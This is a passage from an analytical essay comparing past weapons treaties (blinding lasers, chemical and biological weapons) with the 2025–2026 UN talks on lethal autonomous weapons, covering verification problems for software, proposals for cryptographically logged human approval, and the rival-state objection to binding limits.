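The protocol has no inspectors, so a breach would be discovered mainly through the victims, whose injuries an eye specialist could examine. Compliance appears to have been good, as nobody has documented an army using the banned lasers to blind enemy troops in the three decades since. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and slightly injuring two airmen. China denied it, and the protocol covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness.

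States accepted the ban on blinding lasers because they gave up little by doing so. Armies had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and any army that used the lasers could expect its own troops to be blinded in return. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had campaigned for the ban for years with the help of medical experts. The Pentagon resisted until a few weeks before the agreement, then reversed its policy and cancelled the rifle laser that autumn. No army had yet built its tactics around the weapon, and few manufacturers depended on it. Autonomous weapons are past that stage. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as "already a reality" and spreading fast.

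### Chemical weapons and inspections of private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It covers any toxic chemical unless its owner has a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban therefore also applies to poisons invented after diplomats wrote the treaty.

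Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stockpiles and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. A plant that makes more than a tonne of it in a year must appear in its government's declaration, and one that makes more than ten tonnes must accept inspections. The inspectors give 48 hours' notice, compare the plant with its declaration and can take samples. Before the pandemic they visited about 240 industrial sites a year. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

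By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes and then used sarin and chlorine on its own people. After its government fell in 2024, the inspectors' organisation said it suspected there were more than 100 further sites. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, a nerve agent Russia had never declared. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and voted Russia off the organisation's executive council in 2023, which are mild penalties for such offences.

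Chemical weapons had lost much of their military appeal by the 1990s, because troops with masks and suits can survive them. The United States had already decided to destroy most of its own. Industry support for the Chemical Weapons Convention also mattered. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also ran the Responsible Care programme, helped design inspections that protect trade secrets, and companies let governments practise inspections at their plants. The association also had a financial motive, because the convention restricts trade with countries outside it. It warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

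Even so, the United States limits inspections of its own sites while asking other countries to accept them. The American law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use. The convention created no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one today.

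The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western suspicions grew, but outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a military cause.

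The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical case for the rival-state objection, since the United States kept its promise while the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for a secret weapons program. But the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. President Nixon's advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that poorer countries could copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. These reasons remained sound whatever the Soviet Union did, and the United States did not lose a war or a crisis because it lacked biological weapons.

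The lack of inspections also harmed Soviet trust in the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after visiting their former weapons sites in 1991. Governments spent six years negotiating inspections for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. American drug companies had strongly opposed routine visits, whereas chemical companies had helped to plan the inspections of their own industry.

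Inspections probably explain part of the difference between the chemical and biological treaties, but they don't guarantee compliance. They work best for detecting tonnes of material in large plants. They missed Russia's Novichok because a few grams in a laboratory are easy to hide. Software is even easier to hide.

### What the UN expert group agreed

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later gave the task to a group of governmental experts. According to the UN (2025), the group's 2023 mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so governments could discuss the contents of a treaty without committing to adopt one.

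The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This definition covers the 50 tank-hunting drones in the earlier example, even though their commander chose the type of target. It excludes software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, which is the kind of AI use some people suspect in the Minab school strike.

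The draft bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. States may not use one that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the laws of war for any other reason. They also may not use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as those laws require. For other systems, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it:

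- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself;
- confine it to military objects within a defined perimeter.

This is more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an investigator could check whether an order for the 50 drones specified a valley and an hour. But the draft says only that states "should" take these measures. Most of its outright bans repeat existing law, and it leaves each state to investigate its own breaches. It requires no inspections or declarations and sets no penalties for a state that ignores it.

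The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The final text was weaker than many governments wanted. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed subjects that still needed work, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's power to change its own mission. The December draft had rules on both.

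### Who supports a binding treaty

According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the push at the November conference.

Counts of support for a binding agreement vary. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. The convention has only 128 members, so the larger number must include countries outside it. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted a large majority, 98 states, in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*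 (JURIST, 2026) says the 98 either support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

The opponents include countries with some of the most capable armed forces. At the September meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States praised the agreed text but asked for several more years of expert work and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement, and that Israel also considers existing law sufficient. In another UN transcript, Turkey insisted that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

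Other military powers took less definite positions. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted the group to keep deliberating. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 paper, China had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined partly as weapons that operate without human intervention at any stage and cannot be stopped. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban and still develop almost any other autonomous weapon.

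### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a mandate. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the November conference. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are informative whatever one thinks of a treaty.

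| Stage | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, legal status undecided |
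| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" until the end of the talks. The expert group will therefore work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, JURIST reports. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

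Switzerland can fairly say that the experts now have a definition and a task, but the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*).

The consensus rule is only part of the explanation, because the same convention banned blinding lasers under that rule in 1995, when the major military powers were willing to give them up.

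Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on further talks about autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

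### What Washington and Beijing said in November

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

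Without a text, no one can say what either leader promised. A human is "involved" whether an officer approves every target or only launches the 50 drones. China's phrase covers AI in general and may mean something else. The statements may help diplomats who want to start a serious negotiation, but neither government could show that the other had broken them.

### Why software is harder to inspect than chemicals

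A chemical weapons programme needs raw materials, tanks, pipes and people with protective equipment. Inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out, and traces of a nerve agent can remain after the owner has cleaned up. Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect because an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Even if an inspector saw a drone wait for an operator's approval, its owner could install software the next day that lets it attack without approval, then copy that software to 10,000 more drones without building a new factory.

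An inspector could not confirm that a weapon complies with a treaty just by reading its code. The inspector would also need to know that the army runs the same code in combat, and modern image recognition depends on millions of learned numbers that even the developer cannot fully interpret. Armies also have a good reason to refuse to share the code, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could learn to fool it.

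One proposal is to check records of how weapons are used instead of inspecting their software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep evidence of human control over each attack and use cryptography to show that nobody had altered it.

1. A drone records what its sensors saw, what the software recommended and which officer approved the attack.
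2. The army computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It sends only the hash to an international inspectorate, which learns nothing about the operation.
3. If another state alleges a breach, inspectors ask for the file on that attack and examine it under secrecy rules.
4. They compute the hash again. If it matches, the file is the one the army registered at the time.

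Inspectors could also pick files at random. If an army registered 10,000 attacks in a year and 100 of them had no human approval, inspectors who checked 100 files would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one unapproved attack. But a matching hash does not prove that the army registered every attack or that the original record had not been falsified. Investigators would need other evidence, such as wreckage, satellite pictures or witnesses, to find attacks missing from the register.

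A different approach is to monitor the computers that train AI. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that specialised chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors can later check whether a developer followed agreed rules. This might work for the largest models, which need thousands of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. It would do much less to control drones, because software that recognises a vehicle can run on a small, cheap chip.

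The voluntary exchanges the United States proposed would be easier to arrange. Governments could compare how they test weapons and train operators, which might prevent accidents and misunderstandings. But they would learn only what each chose to disclose, and a state breaking the rules would be unlikely to reveal it.

### When a state loses by binding itself

The rival-state objection is strongest when a weapon gives a real advantage in battle and nobody can reliably detect a breach. A drone that keeps attacking targets after the enemy jams its radio link may meet both conditions. If Ukraine gave up such drones and Russia secretly kept them, more Ukrainian soldiers would be killed or wounded.

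Recent decisions on landmines show how seriously governments take this risk. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, which Russia had never joined. They had kept to it for years, but after Russia invaded Ukraine they came to think that doing so might weaken their defences. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put its neighbours in the same position.

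Treaties can reduce the disadvantage. A protocol to the conventional weapons convention binds its members only towards each other and towards opponents that accept and apply its rules. Poland, for example, would not have to follow the blinding laser protocol in a war against a country that rejected it. Members can also withdraw from the convention with a year's notice, but they normally remain bound by its rules during a war that has already begun. These provisions help a state that knows its rival has refused the rules, but not one whose rival has signed them and is cheating.

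The objection also depends on what the treaty would prohibit. A ban on all autonomous weapons would take away ships' automatic missile defences, but the December draft would allow them. The draft would also allow the drone that survives jamming if its commander limited the target, area and time and could anticipate its effects. The United States already says it keeps appropriate human judgment over the use of force and obeys the laws of war, so it would give up much less by accepting the draft than its opposition suggests, though it would lose some freedom to reinterpret its own policy.

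Some limits are worth keeping even if a rival breaks them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If software had launched the Soviet Union's missiles in response, the mistake would probably have destroyed the Soviet Union as well as the United States. A country does not become safer by giving that decision to a machine because its enemy has done so, so it has reason to keep a human in control even without inspecting the enemy's command system. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, and the Senate committee's text would write a similar American rule into law.

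Fear of a rival can push a country toward automating even nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible if a first strike killed its leaders, though most accounts say it left the last step to officers in a bunker. A country that expects to have only minutes to respond may want more automation. Submarines and other forces that survive a first strike can reduce that pressure by giving its leaders more time to decide.

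The objection has very little force against limits on mass domestic surveillance. If the United States stopped profiling its own residents without individual suspicion, China's army would not gain a weapon or make decisions faster. American agencies might miss some foreign spies, but a court could still approve surveillance of a particular suspect. Congress can impose that limit without waiting for China or Russia to do the same.
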